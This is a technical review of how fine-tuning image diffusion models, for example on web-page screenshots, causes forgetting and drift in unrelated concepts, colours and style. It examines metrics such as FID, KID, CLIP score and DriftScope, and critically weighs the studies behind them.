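The three-part formula needs 50 percent more computation, according to the extended version of *Image is All You Need to Empower Large-scale Diffusion Models* (2023), because the program runs three networks per step instead of two. It also works badly when the prompt is far from the domain. Guidance towards "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" at the same time produced one animal with features of both, and a web page and a fishing boat could blend in the same way. For a boat, the user can set w_d to 0, which gives exactly the base model's picture.

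Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025) isolated the damage to u(∅) in *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*. They replaced only a fine-tuned model's u(∅) with the base model's, without further training. In Versatile Diffusion, which draws variations of a given picture, this lowered the FID from 8.38 to 6.68, so the fine-tuned model's own u(∅) must have been making its pictures worse. One likely cause is too little training on u(∅), because fine-tuning usually removes the prompt or other input in only 5 to 20 percent of examples.

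This replacement is useful inside the domain, but it could increase drift outside it. Suppose training on web pages has shifted both estimates for a picture of a fishing boat equally towards paler colours. Ordinary guidance leaves the size of that shift unchanged. With the base model's u(∅), only the estimate with the prompt is shifted, so guidance multiplies the shift by w. *Domain Guidance* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed the same replacement and showed mathematically that it adds a push towards the training domain.

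At its recommended settings, Ming-Image-0.2-Design doesn't use the estimate u(∅), so damage to u(∅) wouldn't affect its images, but damage to u(c) would.

### Tests on transformer models

The denoising networks in Qwen-Image and Z-Image are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Imagen, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 use an older design called a U-Net. The argument about shared weights applies to both designs, but the more specific explanations need separate tests on each. None of the experiments described here trained a model on web pages and then scored it on unrelated prompts.

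The role of noise levels has the best support. DiT-XL/2 is a transformer, although it generates images from class labels, not text, and *Diffusion Tuning* used it only at 256 by 256 pixels. Soboleva and colleagues also tested T-LoRA on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image transformer from the same family as the base of Pixeled. They used ten subjects and scored how well images matched their prompts. At rank 64, the score rose from 0.247 with ordinary LoRA to 0.280 with T-LoRA, while likeness to the subject hardly changed. T-LoRA trained for 500 steps and ordinary LoRA for 400, so less training can't explain the improvement. At rank 4, the score rose only from 0.263 to 0.268. Every prompt included the new subject, so the test measured how flexibly the model could draw that subject, not what it had forgotten.

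The evidence on guidance in transformers is mixed. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues fine-tuned DiT-XL/2 on three datasets and then restored the original u(∅). The FID improved from 17.12 to 14.51 on scenes and from 18.31 to 17.67 on food, but worsened slightly from 24.05 to 24.15 on everyday objects. They suggest that the everyday objects dataset was so much smaller that the model had enough time to learn it properly, even without labels. Cao and colleagues tested control by text only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a U-Net model.

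Language drift has the least direct evidence. *DCoAR* (2025) addresses it in models that generate a picture as a sequence of tokens, using a remedy adapted from *DreamBooth*, but the drift scores in *DreamBooth* are for Imagen. Drift might also work differently in newer models. A typical U-Net takes information from the encoded words without changing them. In Stable Diffusion 3, 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, words and picture pass through the same stack of layers, which update both, but the loss is computed only on the picture. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) found that information about the prompt fades as the words move through these layers, even before any fine-tuning. Training on web pages could therefore change how such a model represents the word "window", as well as what it draws in response.

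## How can the change be measured, and why do average scores miss it?

The most direct way to see how web page training changed a model is to give the base and trained models the same prompts, seeds and settings, then compare their pictures in pairs. This needs no real photographs and works for any prompt, including ones unrelated to web design, such as "a fishing boat at dawn".

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare same-seed pairs of images from two versions of Muse, a Google image model. The two images in each pair had much the same content, so the raters could concentrate on quality. This works less well after heavy training, because the same seed may then produce a completely different composition.

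Software can also score the pairs. Many scores use CLIP, two networks trained on 400 million captioned pictures to turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers, called features. CLIP-I measures how similar the features of two pictures are, and is 1 if the pictures are identical. LPIPS uses the features of another vision network to measure how different two pictures look, and is 0 if the pictures are identical.

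A large difference isn't always damage. The boat may just face the other way, so someone still has to check whether it is a boat. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, can do much of this checking. Tests of *TILDE* (2026), a method for removing concepts from image models, asked such a model yes-or-no questions about the pictures for each concept. This gives the percentage of recognisable pictures per concept, which the tester can compare before and after training.

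### How losses disappear in an average

Suppose a test covers 100 concepts with the same number of pictures for each, and the base model draws every concept recognisably 80 percent of the time. After training on web pages, herons and squirrel fish fall to 30 percent and the other 98 concepts stay the same. The new average is

(98 × 80 + 2 × 30) / 100 = 79 percent

The average has fallen by one point, although the model now usually fails at two things it used to draw well. If ten other concepts improve by ten points each, the average returns to 80 and the test shows no change. If the test had no prompts for herons, even separate results would not show the loss.

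Averages can hide losses in language models too. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) argues that remembering one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. It therefore separates F, the share of questions that a model answers correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, from B, the share that changes from wrong to correct. The change in average accuracy is B − F, so if 10 percent of the answers change from correct to wrong and another 10 percent change from wrong to correct, the average stays the same.

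With image models, some of these flips happen by chance. Suppose a model draws recognisable herons 80 percent of the time both before and after training, but training changes which seeds succeed. If the outcomes before and after are independent, 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent of the pairs go from good to bad and another 16 percent go from bad to good. If the success rate instead falls to 30 percent, 56 percent go from good to bad and 6 percent go from bad to good. A tester therefore needs to count the flips in both directions for each concept. Harmon and colleagues make a similar correction for lucky guesses in multiple-choice tests.

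### FID

To find the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between two sets of pictures, a program passes every picture through Inception, a network trained to sort about a million photographs into 1,000 categories, and records 2,048 features for each. It then calculates

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariances, tables of how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Tr is the sum of the numbers on a table's diagonal.

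FID compares only the averages and covariances of image features. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted 512 images of random noise until their feature averages and covariances matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs. This is an extreme case that no ordinary image model would produce, but it shows that images can have a good FID without looking like photographs.

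The number of pictures also affects the score. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) describes a substantial bias in small samples. In Chen's tests on CIFAR, a collection of tiny photographs, two sets of real pictures had an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 pictures each and 1.99 with 25,000 each. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) notes that the bias also depends on the model, so using the same number of pictures for both models doesn't fully remove it.

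When FID does get worse, it doesn't show why. *CADMA* (2026) points out that a single number of this kind can't separate lower picture quality from lower diversity. The worse model can also get the better FID. In the Muse comparison, people preferred the full model's pictures 92.5 percent of the time and those of a version stopped early 6.9 percent of the time, but the full model had the worse FID, at 21.40 compared with 18.42.

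### KID and why it misses a few lost concepts

Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, uses the same 2,048 features. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed it as an improvement on FID. It is

KID = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y), with k(x, y) = (x·y/2048 + 1)³

where x and x′ are the features of two pictures from the first set, y and y′ come from the second set, and E is the average over such pairs. The function k measures how similar two pictures are. If pictures resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set, KID is high.

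KID is unbiased even in small samples, though its scores still vary by chance. Because it uses a third power, it can also detect some differences that FID misses, but Chen notes that it too can be zero for two different sets. Like FID, it gave a better score to the Muse pictures that people disliked, 0.0080 against 0.0105.

The formula also shows how weakly KID responds to local damage. Suppose training replaces a share f of the base model's pictures with failures and leaves the distribution of the rest unchanged. Then

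KID(base, trained) = f² × KID(lost pictures, failures)

KID is the squared distance between two averages in a larger feature space. If failures replace a fraction f of the pictures, the unchanged pictures cancel out, which leaves f times the difference between the average of the lost pictures and the average of the failures. KID squares this difference, so it is proportional to f².

In the example with 100 concepts, two concepts lose 50 points each, so 1 percent of all pictures change from good to bad. That makes f 0.01 and f² 0.0001. Even if the lost pictures were very different from the failures that replaced them, with a KID of 0.1, the KID between the two models would be only 0.00001. Chance could easily hide damage that small, because Chen measured a KID of about 0.0001 between two sets of 2,500 real pictures that differed only by chance.

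Developers more often compare each model with real photographs. The difference between the models' scores then also depends on the base model's existing errors. Their effect can be larger than that of the damage and can work in either direction, so the damaged model might score better than the base model.

Both problems come from pooling the pictures. A tester could calculate KID for only the heron pictures, where f would be 0.5 and f² would be 0.25.

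### CLIP score

CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced it for judging captions without comparing them with captions written by people. The formula, as given in *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023), is

CLIP score = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where c and v are CLIP's features for the text and the picture. The cosine, cos, is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

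CLIP scores each picture separately, so a tester can average the scores by concept. But it reduces the whole prompt to one list of numbers and the whole picture to another, so if the prompt asks for three apples, a picture of five may score almost as well. The score also barely reflects changes that the prompt doesn't mention. If a model moves a fishing boat to one side to leave room for a headline, the picture still matches the prompt "a fishing boat at dawn". A model that draws nearly the same boat for every seed can also score as well as one that draws a different boat each time.

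### Counting thousands of visual patterns

A tester can't list everything a general model can draw. A sparse autoencoder partly avoids this problem by finding recurring patterns in pictures automatically. It is a network that rewrites a picture's features as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary, each with a number for its strength.

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, built a dictionary of 32,000 patterns. They used features from DINOv2, a vision network that learned from pictures without labels. They then compared 10,000 real pictures with pictures that models generated from the same captions, and scored each pattern k:

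δ(k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g − r))

Here g is the pattern's average strength in the generated pictures, and r is its average strength in the real ones. A score of 0.5 means g and r are equal. Bohacek and colleagues called a pattern suppressed if it scored below 0.1 and exaggerated if it scored above 0.9. These thresholds correspond to a difference of about 2.2 between g and r in either direction.

One study tested four older models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5. Exaggerated patterns included palm trees and wooden backgrounds. Suppressed patterns included bird feeders and, in all four models, the plain white areas of documents. Web pages are full of such areas, so training on web pages might correct this fault.

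Laria and colleagues, who developed DriftScope, used drift scores of this kind on 10,000 prompts to find out what further training changes. To study customisation, which teaches a model a new subject, they tested six methods on photographs of a dog. The scores for an unadapted baseline clustered tightly around 0.5. After customisation they spread towards 0 and 1, which means many patterns had become much stronger or weaker. The amount of spread depended on the method.

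Concept removal trains a model to stop drawing something. Laria and colleagues tested eleven methods for removing nudity and again found scores spread towards both ends. These plots cover one dog and one removal target, so they are good for comparing methods but show little about how the damage varies with the subject.

A score near 0 or 1 shows that the model has changed, but the change may be an improvement. Bohacek and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version trained on human preferences and found that the patterns in the preference-trained version's pictures were closer to those in real pictures. Comparing the two models without real pictures would have made this improvement look like drift.

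The scores can also miss changes in rare patterns, because the formula averages over all pictures. If a pattern appears in 1 percent of pictures with a strength of 5, its average strength is 0.05. If it vanishes, its score moves only from 0.5 to 0.49. Bohacek and colleagues add that the method can't find concepts that DINOv2 represents poorly. Small lettering may well be one of them.

### Using generated pictures to recognise real ones

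Zero-shot classification tests whether a model's pictures of a thing still resemble the real thing. In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) had an image model generate 240 pictures of each category, such as each kind of flower. They generated 30 pictures with each of eight prompt templates, including "a photo of a" and "art of the". They used the pictures' DINOv2 features to calculate a typical range for each category, then assigned each real photograph to the category it fitted best.

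This method recognised 81.4 percent of the photographs in Flowers-102, which covers 102 kinds of flower. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, it reached 71.4 percent, and each better version of Stable Diffusion scored higher than the last. Accuracy therefore seems to reflect how well a model can draw the categories. The real photographs stay the same, so if accuracy falls after further training, the generated pictures must have changed.

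Laria and colleagues had already combined this type of test with same-seed pairs in *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization* (2024). For DriftScope they also generated 240 pictures per class, but represented each class by a prototype, the average of its pictures' CLIP features. A real photograph counts as a rose if its features are closer to the rose prototype than to any other.

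A prototype is an average, so it can still work when many of the pictures behind it are failures. If only 30 percent of a model's roses are recognisable and the other 70 percent fail in different ways, the rose prototype may still be closer to real roses than any other prototype. If the failures all look like peonies, the rose prototype may end up among the peonies. A class can also lose accuracy when its own pictures haven't changed. If the peony prototype moves towards roses, the program will start to label photographs of roses as peonies.

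For concept removal, the largest drop Laria and colleagues report is 18.9 points, from SPM, a method that removes a concept with a small add-on. They found that FID and KID stayed flat while a model was still usable and changed clearly only once it was close to useless. This is consistent with how pooled scores are calculated.

The evidence is weaker for customisation. Laria and colleagues used DreamBooth, Ruiz and colleagues' method for teaching a model a subject from a few photographs. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 this way, accuracy on Flowers-102 fell by an average of 2.88 points, with a standard deviation of 12.21 across the fine-tuned models. They interpret the large spread as a sign that particular concepts are unstable, which fits their wider claim that individual classes lose accuracy unnoticed.

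The spread doesn't support that claim. Suppose six models were fine-tuned, the number of subjects in their later word search. If five gained 2.1 points each and one lost 27.8, the mean would be −2.88 and the standard deviation 12.21. Three models gaining 8.3 points each and three losing 14.0 would give the same figures. Each model's change is already an average over all 102 kinds of flower, so an ordinary average score would show the losses in the worst models.

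Conversely, every model might forget roses and improve slightly on other flowers, which would leave both the mean and the spread near zero. So the standard deviation shows that the result depends heavily on the subject or the training run, but showing that classes suffer unnoticed requires each model's accuracy on each kind of flower, before and after training. With six models, the standard error of the mean would be about 5 points, so the average fall of 2.88 could be due to chance.

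### How DriftScope searches for changed words

All these tests need a list of prompts or classes. DriftScope instead searches for words that two checkpoints treat differently. It relies on cross-attention, the part of a U-Net through which the prompt influences the picture:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = AV

The network calculates Q from the unfinished picture, and K and V from the encoded words. The number d is the length of the lists in Q and K, and softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. The result is a table, A, called the attention map. As *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) explains, each entry is the weight of one word at one place in the picture.

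DriftScope measures the difference between two checkpoints on a prompt p by

D(p) = (1/S) Σₛ Σₗ ‖A_base − A_trained‖₁

This adds up the absolute differences between the two models' maps over all chosen layers l, then averages them over S seeds. Laria and colleagues preferred absolute to squared differences because the results pointed to particular words more clearly and varied less between seeds.

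To find words with a high D, the program starts from a template such as "A photo of a [MASK]". A language model trained for this task fills in the blank, and an adjustable string of numbers placed before the template affects which word it produces. A fixed table then converts the word into the image model's vocabulary. Both image models run the first four steps of drawing the image, and the program calculates how to adjust the numbers so that the next word gives a larger difference. It changes only these numbers, not the image models' weights.

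Laria and colleagues ran this search 100 times for each of five templates and kept the five words that came up most often. Both checkpoints then generated 100 pictures for each word, using the same seeds. For comparison, they reversed the search to find words with a small difference. The table gives the average scores for the resulting pairs of pictures.

| Training and base model | CLIP-I, high-drift words | CLIP-I, low-drift words | LPIPS, high-drift words | LPIPS, low-drift words |
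|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Removal with ESD, SD 1.4 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Removal with SPM, SD 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Removal with Scissorhands, SD 1.4 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| DreamBooth, SD 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| DreamBooth, SD 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| DreamBooth, SD 3.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

For concept removal, the search worked best with SPM. Low-drift words gave almost identical pictures, while high-drift words gave clearly different ones. After SPM had removed nudity, the high-drift words were "body", "woman", "baby", "goddess" and "sheet", mostly close to the target. ESD, which retrains the model's own weights, produced stranger results, such as "seal" changing from a marine animal to the outside of a house. Scissorhands damaged nearly everything, so the search found little difference between words.

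For customisation, the differences were small. Laria and colleagues also used Q-Eval, a network trained on human judgements of picture quality and fit to the prompt. The high-drift words scored 0.39 with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.69 with 3.5, which they take as a sign that 3.5 resists damage better. But the gap was almost the same for the low-drift words, which scored 0.42 and 0.71. A general difference in quality between the two base models would explain both gaps.

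Some of the words may be artifacts of the search. "Target" is among the top five for four of the six subjects taught to Stable Diffusion 1.5, including a sofa and a ring, perhaps because the language model that fills the blanks produces it often. A comparison with randomly chosen words would show whether the search finds more damage than guessing.

The ablation experiment used long prompts like those people share online instead of short templates. After training on images of a dog, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced noticeably different pictures for a prompt containing "Facebook". Drift therefore also occurs with realistic prompts, though these examples don't measure how often.

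The search takes a lot of compute because examining one trained model requires 500 runs, and for every update within a run, both image models must generate the first steps for several seeds. The user also needs the weights of both models, which are available for open-weights models. Zero-shot classification on Flowers-102 instead requires generating 24,480 pictures from each checkpoint, or 240 per class.

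### What a changed attention map proves

*Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) sets out the cross-attention formula, in which the map A determines where a word has influence and V determines what the word contributes there. If training alters only V in one layer, that layer's output changes, but its map stays the same for the same input. The word "window" could still influence the same part of the picture but produce a browser window there. Later maps would probably change too, because the unfinished picture is now different, but the size of that change needn't match the visible damage.

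Maps can also be wrong about what is in the picture. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) deals with prompts where Stable Diffusion leaves out a subject, such as a frog, so the map for that subject does not match what the model drew. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise treats maps as useful evidence of a word's influence, but not as reliable outlines of objects.

*Diffusion Probe* (2026) supports using attention as an early warning. It found that pictures with missing or distorted objects tended to have scattered attention maps in the early drawing steps, including in a FLUX model. It is therefore reasonable for DriftScope to look only at the first four steps. The same-seed pictures that follow are still needed to show whether a word with a changed map has lost its meaning, changed its look or merely moved an object.

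### Transformers without separate cross-attention

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, the words and the picture share one attention operation. DriftScope can still take the part of the table that connects places in the picture with words, but the weights mean something slightly different from those in a U-Net, where each place's weights for the words add up to 1. In joint attention, that total also includes the place's weights for other parts of the picture. If training increases a place's weights for its surroundings, its weights for all the words shrink, even if the words' relative importance stays the same.

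*ConceptAttention* (2025) gets sharper maps from such transformers by comparing attention outputs instead of attention weights. These outputs include the effect of V, so they might also be better for finding drift, but DriftScope doesn't use them.

DriftScope runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but the results are poor. High-drift and low-drift words have the same CLIP-I score, 0.81, and nearly the same LPIPS. More worryingly, for five of the six subjects, some words appear on both the most-changed and least-changed lists. After training on a car, the two lists share "girl", "woman", "man" and "boy". With the two U-Net models, the only shared word is "baby", for one subject.

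Laria and colleagues report no results for Qwen-Image, Z-Image, or any model trained on web pages. For these models, same-seed pictures and separate counts for each concept are safer evidence because neither depends on how the network handles attention.

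## Which abilities are lost, and how badly?

Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) showed in *Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization* that even very small training runs can damage unrelated abilities. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on single subjects, using about five photographs of each, and then tested it on flowers, food, aircraft and other things not in the photographs. They call such losses open-world forgetting, because a general model has learned too many things for any test to cover.

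### Recognisable objects

The ten subjects were a lamp, a vase, two people, a cat, a dog, a lighthouse, a waterfall, a bicycle and a car. For each subject, Laria and colleagues made one model with DreamBooth, by training a LoRA, and another with Custom Diffusion, which changes only the key and value weights in cross-attention. The losses occurred even though they took DreamBooth's usual precaution of adding 200 pictures of ordinary lamps, dogs and so on, generated by the base model, to the training data.

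To find out which concepts had suffered, they used the denoising network itself as a classifier. The program adds noise to a real photograph and has the network estimate that noise once for each class name, with the name as the prompt. The average error for class i is

eᵢ = E ‖ε − f(zₜ, t, cᵢ; θ)‖²

where cᵢ is the encoded class name. The program then chooses the class with the smallest error. Suppose that for a photograph of a vacuum cleaner the base model's error is smallest with the prompt "vacuum cleaner", but after fine-tuning it is smallest with "microwave". Training has then weakened the model's connection between the word and the object.

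The table shows the percentage of photographs that the DreamBooth models classified correctly, averaged over the ten subjects. The last column shows how many percentage points accuracy fell for the class that lost the most with LoRA.

| Test set | Photographs per class | Base model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Worst class, LoRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 (animals, vehicles) | 50 | 81.6 | 75.9 | 69.9 | 32.4 |
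| STL-10 (animals, vehicles) | 50 | 93.0 | 91.3 | 87.0 | 18.6 |
| Pets | 14 | 86.9 | 82.6 | 79.1 | 36.4 |
| Flowers-102 | 5 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 43.2 | 64.0 |
| ObjectNet (household objects) | 5 | 28.5 | 25.3 | 21.5 | 56.0 |
| Food | 5 | 71.1 | 65.5 | 61.5 | 56.0 |
| Aircraft | 5 | 23.4 | 19.4 | 16.0 | 58.0 |

Accuracy fell on all seven sets. With LoRA, each drop is at least 2.6 times its standard error across the ten models, so the choice of subjects is unlikely to explain it.

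The figures for single classes are much less certain. Laria and colleagues report losses of more than 60 points for some classes, but in their averaged results only flowers lose that much (64 points with DreamBooth and 66 with Custom Diffusion), and they don't say which flowers. The only class they name is the vacuum cleaner, which the models misclassified as a microwave, a drill or a laptop. No other test set fell by more than 58 points on average, so the vacuum cleaner figure probably comes from a single model.

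The flowers test has five photographs per class, so each photograph is worth 20 points of a class's accuracy, and picking the worst of about a hundred classes tends to pick one that scored badly partly by chance. When Laria and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the base model, average accuracy on flowers fell by only 0.7 points, but accuracy on the worst class still fell by 42. The worst-class falls of 32 points on CIFAR-10 and 36 on Pets are better evidence, because those sets have more photographs per class and fewer classes to choose from.

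A wrong classification also doesn't show how bad the model's own pictures have become. If the errors for "vacuum cleaner" and "microwave" were already nearly equal, a tiny change could reverse their order while the model still drew good vacuum cleaners.

Laria and colleagues ran 10,000 user-written prompts through the base and fine-tuned models with the same seeds. Some pairs of images differed only in colour or detail, but in others the fine-tuned model produced an entirely different scene that no longer fitted the prompt. Images of subjects closely related to the trained one, such as a "hound" or a "pooch" after training on a dog, changed more than images from the general prompts.

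Laria and colleagues repeated the same-seed comparison on three transformer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and Sana, and found similar changes. This shows that newer models also change, but it's weak evidence that they lose abilities. Storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory also produced similar changes. The researchers count this as forgetting too, but the comparison may instead be detecting many harmless differences.

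The average loss may depend on the test. Laria's later DriftScope experiments compared real photographs with generated ones. In those experiments, the change in average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Flowers-102 after DreamBooth training ranged from a 2.9-point drop to a 1.0-point gain.

*ERUDIFF* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for teaching image models to draw things that a prompt only implies, such as a violin for "Albert Einstein's favorite musical instruments". A plain version of this training taught the model about the violin but damaged its ability to draw Einstein. Guo and colleagues prevented this by spending about a fifth of the training steps on prompts that name their subject directly, including "Albert Einstein" alone. Training on captions such as "home page for a bakery" might similarly weaken a model's ability to draw bakeries.

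### Combinations and prompt-following

The most relevant test of how post-training affects combinations of objects comes from *Exploring the AI Obedience* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Many image models fail to produce a plain area of an exact colour because they add texture or shading. To fix this, Li, Liu and colleagues trained a rank-16 LoRA on Qwen-Image for 3,000 steps, using images of flat colour and prompts that specified the colours by code.

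Li and colleagues then ran GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The fine-tuned model scored worse than the base model on every task, including counting, placing objects and matching colours to them. Its colour matching got worse even though it had been trained on colours, probably because the training images contained no objects. They show the size of the losses only in a chart.

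The benefit within the domain was small and uncertain. Li and colleagues report that the average error on images of a single colour fell from 0.083 to 0.048 in one table but only to 0.079 in another, and they do not explain the difference.

This training was unusually harsh. A flat colour is a much narrower domain than web pages, the training images were only 384 by 384 pixels, and the learning rate was six times what Guo and colleagues used for Qwen-Image. A web design LoRA trained on varied, full-size screenshots could do less damage. Still, the result shows that a small add-on can damage the general abilities of a recent 20-billion-parameter model.

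Training on broader domains has had different effects. In *T2I-ConBench*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the transformer PixArt-α on about 2,500 pictures of nature and then about 4,200 of people. Afterwards, its FID on everyday scenes had worsened from 26.3 to 30.0, but its score for combining objects was still 0.338.

### Colour and texture

Laria and colleagues also measured changes in colour. They plotted every pixel on a standard chart that describes colour separately from brightness, to get a distribution of colours for each set of pictures. Their Color Drift Index is the Wasserstein distance between two such distributions, which is roughly how far the colours of one set would have to move across the chart to match the other. They also calculated KID, which responds more to texture and shape.

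The study used 19 prompts, 18 for common subjects and one empty, and generated 1,000 pictures per prompt with each model. As a control, it compared two sets of pictures from the base model, generated with different seeds. The table gives some of the results for DreamBooth with LoRA, averaged over the ten models. The KID values are on a larger scale than usual, so they can only be compared within the table.

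| Subject of the prompt | Colour drift, control | Colour drift, fine-tuned | KID, control | KID, fine-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pedestrian | 0.14 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 3.22 |
| Chair | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Forest | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 2.79 |
| Car | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 1.41 |

On average, colours differed about five times as much as they did between two sets from the base model. The type of change varied with the subject. Chairs changed a lot in colour but relatively little in KID, while forests did the opposite. These results are stronger evidence than those for single flower classes because they come from thousands of pictures and include a control.

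In another experiment, Laria and colleagues changed the background colour of the training photographs, which affected the colours in the model's pictures of unrelated things. Many web pages have white or pale backgrounds, so a model trained on web design may well draw paler pictures of everything else.

Guo and colleagues describe similar damage in FLUX.1-dev, a much newer model than Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared EruDiff with supervised fine-tuning and two kinds of reward training, all meant to make pictures scientifically accurate, for example by showing a napkin floating without gravity. On their main accuracy test, the base model scored 23.3, supervised fine-tuning 28.6, the better kind of reward training 31.7 and EruDiff 33.7. But when prompted for ordinary things, the supervised and reward-trained models produced unrealistic watermelons and a cat with the wrong colours.

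These examples show that training can improve a model in its domain while making its picture of a watermelon worse, but they don't show how often this happens. Guo and colleagues chose the pictures themselves, in a paper that promotes EruDiff as the better method, and they give no general scores from before and after training. Their user study had seven participants and asked only about scientific accuracy and fit to the prompt, so it didn't measure the loss of general abilities either.

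### How the loss grows

Training more of the weights did more damage in the 2024 study. Average accuracy over the seven test sets fell by 8.0 points when DreamBooth trained the whole denoising network, by 4.0 points with a DreamBooth LoRA, and by 3.1 points with Custom Diffusion, which changes only a small part of the network.

The choice of training pictures mattered more. Without extra pictures of ordinary class members, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.2 percent, 18 points below the base model. Using 50 extra pictures raised it to 76.1 percent, but using 2,000 raised it only to 77.1 percent. Colour drift fell from 0.87 with no extra pictures to 0.64 with 50 and 0.51 with 2,000. A firm that trains only on screenshots is also using no extra pictures, although its screenshots will be far more varied than five photographs of a lamp.

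Damage can also build up over several rounds of training. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025), Stable Diffusion learned a dog, a toy, a cat, a backpack and a soft toy, one after another. With plain fine-tuning, a prompt for the dog increasingly produced whatever the model had learned last. The earliest subjects again degraded most when the order was reversed, so the order mattered more than the subject. A firm that trains a model on posters and then on web pages should therefore retest it on posters.

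Evidence on the learning rate comes mainly from language models. According to *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), a training step can cause more forgetting when the current model fits the new data poorly and its loss is therefore high. With a constant learning rate, the risk is therefore usually greatest at the start. This would suggest smaller steps early in training, whereas Li and colleagues used the full rate from the first step. But an image model's loss also depends heavily on the noise level, so a high loss doesn't necessarily mean that a screenshot is unfamiliar.

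Training too hard on a reward can also lead to reward hacking that makes the content of pictures unrecognisable, according to earlier findings cited in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025).

Larger models may resist damage better, but the evidence is poor. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports FIDs (lower is better) of about 55 for SDXL and about 70 for the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 after fine-tuning, and concludes that larger models are more robust. But SDXL may have scored better before fine-tuning too, so the relevant comparison is how much each model's score changed.

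None of these experiments separates the effects of dataset size from those of narrowness. Laria and colleagues extended their classification test to 101 subjects, training a separate model on each, and the average accuracy hardly changed. This supports their use of ten subjects as a sample, but it doesn't show the effect of training one model on all 101 subjects together, which would be closer to training it on a varied set of web pages.

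### When training helps elsewhere

Post-training can also improve results on prompts unlike those in the training set. *PromptEcho* (2026) used a vision-language model to reward Z-Image for following prompts. Z-Image's score rose from 86.90 to 87.92 on DPG-Bench, a test with long, detailed prompts. The largest gains were in the properties of objects (1.55 points) and the relations between them (1.13 points). Z-Image and a second model with a different architecture also improved on GenEval and another test of prompt-following, though neither model was trained specifically for those tests.

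The reward probably explains much of this. Putting the right object in the right place is useful in almost any picture, so a reward for it encourages an ability that other prompts need. But a reward for attractive web pages might mostly encourage pale backgrounds and neat columns.

Broad training data can also help. In *Fine-T2I* (2026), people preferred two models' pictures after fine-tuning on a large and varied dataset, for both quality and how well they followed instructions. This contrasts with Li and colleagues' flat colours, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the contrast comes from variety.

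Even narrow training can improve a general score. When Huang and colleagues trained PixArt-α on two dogs, a cat and a sneaker, one after another, its FID on everyday scenes improved from 26.3 to 19.8. They attribute such gains to the high quality of the training pictures. But the pet and sneaker pictures were real photographs, like those used to calculate FID, whereas the nature and people sets that made FID worse were generated by a FLUX model. FID may therefore have improved because PixArt-α's pictures came to look more like photographs, without any improvement in its knowledge of other subjects.

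### How far the findings reach

The detailed measurements of lost objects and changed colours come from models trained on one subject at a time. Three other studies are closer to domain training, but their evidence is limited. Li and colleagues report general scores, but for an extremely narrow domain, flat colours. Guo and colleagues provide only selected examples for scientific scenes. Huang and colleagues report general averages for their nature and people sets, which could hide the loss of particular concepts.

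None of these studies trained a model on web pages. The closest case is still SenseNova's infographic model, whose general scores hardly changed. Judging by these experiments, the most likely side effect for a web design firm's model is a change in colour. The experiments give no reliable way to predict how many objects the model would lose, or which ones.

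## How do style and variety shift?

A prompt leaves many details unspecified. "A fishing boat at dawn" doesn't give the colour of the boat, the camera angle, or whether the image is a photograph or a painting. A model's default look is how it usually fills in such details, and its diversity is how much they vary from one seed to the next. Training on web pages can change either one without changing the other.

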